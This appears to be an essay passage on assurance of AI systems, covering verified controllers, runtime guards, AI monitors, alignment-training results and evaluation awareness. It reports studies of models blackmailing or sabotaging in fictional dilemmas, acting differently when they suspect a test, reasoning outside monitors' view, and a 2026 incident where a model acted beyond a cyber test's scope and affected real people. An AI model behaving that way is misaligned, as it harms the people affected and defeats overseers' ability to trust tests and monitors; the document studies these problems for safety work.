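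Control software can work the same way. Suppose a model writes a program for a valve and proves that the valve closes whenever the measured pressure exceeds 10 bar. The engineers then need no evidence about the model, but people still have to write a requirement that rules out useless programs and allows for sensor error. A program that keeps the valve closed forever would also meet the 10 bar requirement, and if the sensor reads 2 bar too low, the valve can stay open until the real pressure reaches 12 bar.

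In their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby extend the idea to plans, schedules and other designs that a simulator or analysis tool can check. If the tool finds a fault, the model receives the details and produces a new design. Some decisions can also be partly checked. A model that refuses a loan might also output an explanation that it would have approved the loan if the applicant earned $5,000 more, and a program can compare this explanation with the bank's written policy. However, such explanations can be manipulated. Tools are also limited to the kinds of design they were built to check, so an aerodynamic simulator might not work for an aircraft whose left and right sides differ.

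For robots, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the model help turn sensor data into an explicit description of objects and their positions, which other software can use to check plans. In this design, the model does not control the motors directly, and a Simplex arrangement guards the learned controller.

This software can reject a plan that takes the robot through a wall. But if the model has recorded a sleeping child as a pile of blankets, a plan to put a box there may pass. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors carry over into the description, and want the perception software to report "unknown" when its uncertainty is too high. That doesn't help when the model assigns high confidence to a wrong label, so the robot also needs limits on speed and force that don't depend on the description.

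The right limits depend on where the robot works. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, compare a humanoid robot in a care home with the same robot in a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people, so it has to limit the force of any contact. In the factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need a way to disable the robot before they approach it. A company that sells a general-purpose model can't anticipate every setting where it will be used, which supports Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to assess the whole application.

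| Job of the model | What conventional software can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Planning for a robot | Speed, force and whether each step is allowed | Whether the objects are what the model has recorded |
| Writing control software | Whether the program meets a written requirement | Whether the requirement is what the plant needs |
| Advising a plant operator | Whether a recommended setting is within limits | Whether the diagnosis is right |

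### Advice that only a person or another model can judge

Suppose the plant operator asks whether a vibrating pump will last until Friday. A program can reject advice to run the pump above its rated speed, but it can't detect a wrong diagnosis unless someone has written down how to make the right one. The engineers could ask the question several times with small changes that shouldn't affect the answer. If the answers differ, the operator knows not to rely on them, but matching answers may all contain the same mistake.

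The plant's conventional shutdown system still protects against excess pressure, whatever the adviser recommends. The remaining risks are harms that no automatic trip covers, such as a needless shutdown or a slow leak that the operator ignores because the model's explanation was reassuring.

The operator is also a check, but not always a reliable one. Bloomfield and Rushby recall the 1989 Kegworth air crash, in which 47 people died. A fan blade broke in the left engine of a Boeing 737, and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots were used to earlier versions of the aircraft, in which cabin air came from the right engine, so they shut that engine down, although several instruments indicated that the fault was in the left one. An AI adviser in such a cockpit would have to work out what the pilots wrongly believed and point them to the contrary evidence. An adviser that accepted their diagnosis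 and helped them act on it would make the mistake harder to correct.

For long, open-ended tasks, the checker is often another model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced model reviews a second model's actions and written reasoning so that the second can be stopped before it causes harm. Bloomfield and Rushby accept AI-based checkers if they are diverse and "demonstrably more reliable" than the systems they monitor.

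This is difficult to demonstrate. By the rule of three, a monitor must catch all of 3,000 harmful actions in testing to show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. Testers have to stage most of these actions, as they do for other guards, and staged actions may be easier to catch than real ones. Two models trained on much the same text may also share errors, as two perception systems do. McDermid and colleagues suggest judging the strength of a model's guardrails by using safety engineering's analysis of common failures.

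Monitors may also have less information to use in future. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch a model's bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Wan and colleagues' limit on guards implies that as the written record becomes less informative, a monitor that reads only that record must miss more harmful actions or block more harmless ones.

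Lindsey's team is working on monitors that read the model's internal activity instead. Such a monitor serves as a guard, but engineers can rely on it only if they understand the relevant part of the model. The dependability route then requires the same kind of evidence as the trustworthiness route.

### What alignment training has achieved

Bloomfield and Rushby call alignment intractable because a language model produces true and false statements by the same process. Further training suppresses many of the harmful statements but can't be perfect, because the remaining defects are individually rare and there are huge numbers of them.

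Bloomfield and Rushby quote an example from Philip Koopman that shows why the number of faults matters. One system has 100 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000, each appearing once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the developers of the first system have seen practically all of its faults and can fix them. The developers of the second have seen only about 1% of its faults, and after they fix those, the system still fails about once in a million uses.

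This arithmetic assumes that developers remove faults one at a time. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that some training changes behaviour in situations very unlike the training examples. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail or sabotaging research, and measured how often it did.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
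|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model also explains its values | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the model advises a user who faces a dilemma | About 1% |

Training on the advice conversations matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the data, even though the user faces the dilemma in these conversations and the model only advises. The resulting model also did better in a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so an assurance case that cited only that score would be misleading.

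In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten measurable alignment failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic cautions that nobody tested whether these gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

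OpenAI had less success with a related method. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained one model on documents about well-behaved AI and another on documents about badly behaved AI. The two got similar alignment scores in realistic chat and agent tests. Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

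These findings are compatible, because small differences in the training data can have large effects. In Kutasov and colleagues' advice data, a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of 1%. Developers can test whether a dataset works, but they can't yet reliably predict whether it will, so each new model needs new evidence.

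Training can make models much better behaved, so "intractable" is too strong a word for that problem. It is closer to the truth about assurance, because nobody knows how to convert a 1% rate in dilemmas designed to tempt the model into a failure rate in service.

A theory of when good behaviour carries over would help, and *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) offers the beginnings of one. It studies how many stated requirements a learner must train on before it also meets related ones it hasn't encountered. The guarantees depend on how well the whole family of requirements represents what people want. For a plant adviser, someone would still have to decide what good advice is.

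### Models that recognise a test

Test evidence supports a claim about a model in service only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in service. UK AISI reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose testers run 3,000 trials and find no misbehaviour. The rule of three would normally let them claim a rate below one in 1,000. If the model behaves differently whenever it classifies its input as a test, and it classifies 96% of the trials that way, only 120 trials show how it behaves otherwise. Those 120 support only a claim of a rate below one in 40. Even that claim is generous, because the 120 trials are the ones that looked least like tests rather than a random sample.

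The loss is smaller if suspicion doesn't affect behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance, and all 3,000 trials would count for a model that had it. They would also count if the model suspected a test just as often in real use. The 96% figure therefore means that testers have to measure how suspicion affects behaviour, but it doesn't by itself show that the test results are wrong.

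The available measurements suggest that it matters whether a model thinks it is being tested. According to cheema, Anthropic found that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how the choices changed. An earlier case is clearer. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but that the rate rose to roughly 8% when researchers partly suppressed the model's internal signal that it was being tested.

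A model's suspicion that its situation is simulated can also make it behave worse. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of an earlier model, Mythos 5, with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in nine of 43 runs the model acted outside the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

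When a model recognises a test, the result can therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic, so engineers can't correct for it with a fixed safety margin. Newer models did better in the replays, but repeating the same tests won't show whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which it is.

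After the incident, UK AISI improved its isolation and monitoring. Its paper *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The institute thus took the dependability route for its own laboratory, although it also studies the models themselves.

### How a developer combines the two routes

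Bloomfield and Rushby are only partly right that developers of AI-heavy systems lean towards making the model trustworthy. Some of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) are about the models, for example that severe hidden misalignment across most situations is very unlikely. Others are about measures outside the models, including monitoring, isolated environments and reviews of code changes.

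External checks are weakest against misalignment that is hidden and pervasive. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or limited to certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" if it is hidden and pervasive. For hidden, pervasive misalignment, the argument therefore relies more on evidence that the model doesn't have it. Part of that evidence comes from alignment tests, but they are also least able to rule out this kind of misalignment, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

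Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to strengthen the external checks makes sense here, but those checks don't become easier to build just because alignment is difficult. If neither route gives enough assurance, the remaining option is to give the model less authority. For example, the plant could let it suggest maintenance dates but give it no access to live alarms.

### Whether human-level AI has to be far off

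In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby judged that human-level general AI was remote. They held that such AI needs the ability to build and reason with general models of the world, which language models lack, and that humans' real power comes from cooperation and culture as well as intelligence. They therefore urged governments to concentrate on harms from systems only slightly more powerful than those then available, and called the focus on existential risks a distraction.

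By December 2026, AI models had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They were less reliable at research. In its November post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided.

This progress makes the 2025 judgement, and the advice about priorities that depends on it, look much less secure. The case for external checks doesn't depend on that judgement, because a model can become far more capable and remain opaque, and tests will still cover only a small fraction of what it may do. Bloomfield and Rushby write that existential threats would require "massive assurance" even at low probability, so their demand for more than tests and safeguards inside the model would be stronger if those threats were nearer.

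Concern about alignment doesn't depend on their premise either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

More capable models change which safety arguments are available. McDermid and colleagues describe three: the model is unable to cause unacceptable harm, control measures prevent it from doing so, or the model is trustworthy even though it could cause such harm. As models improve, the argument from inability fails for more tasks, which leaves developers with control and trustworthiness.

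Control measures also differ in how well they work as models become more capable. Lean's kernel can check a proof that no human could have found, and a geofence works for any pilot, as long as every command passes through it. A plant operator who reviews a model's advice must be able to tell when it is wrong, which gets harder as the model's knowledge of the plant exceeds the operator's.
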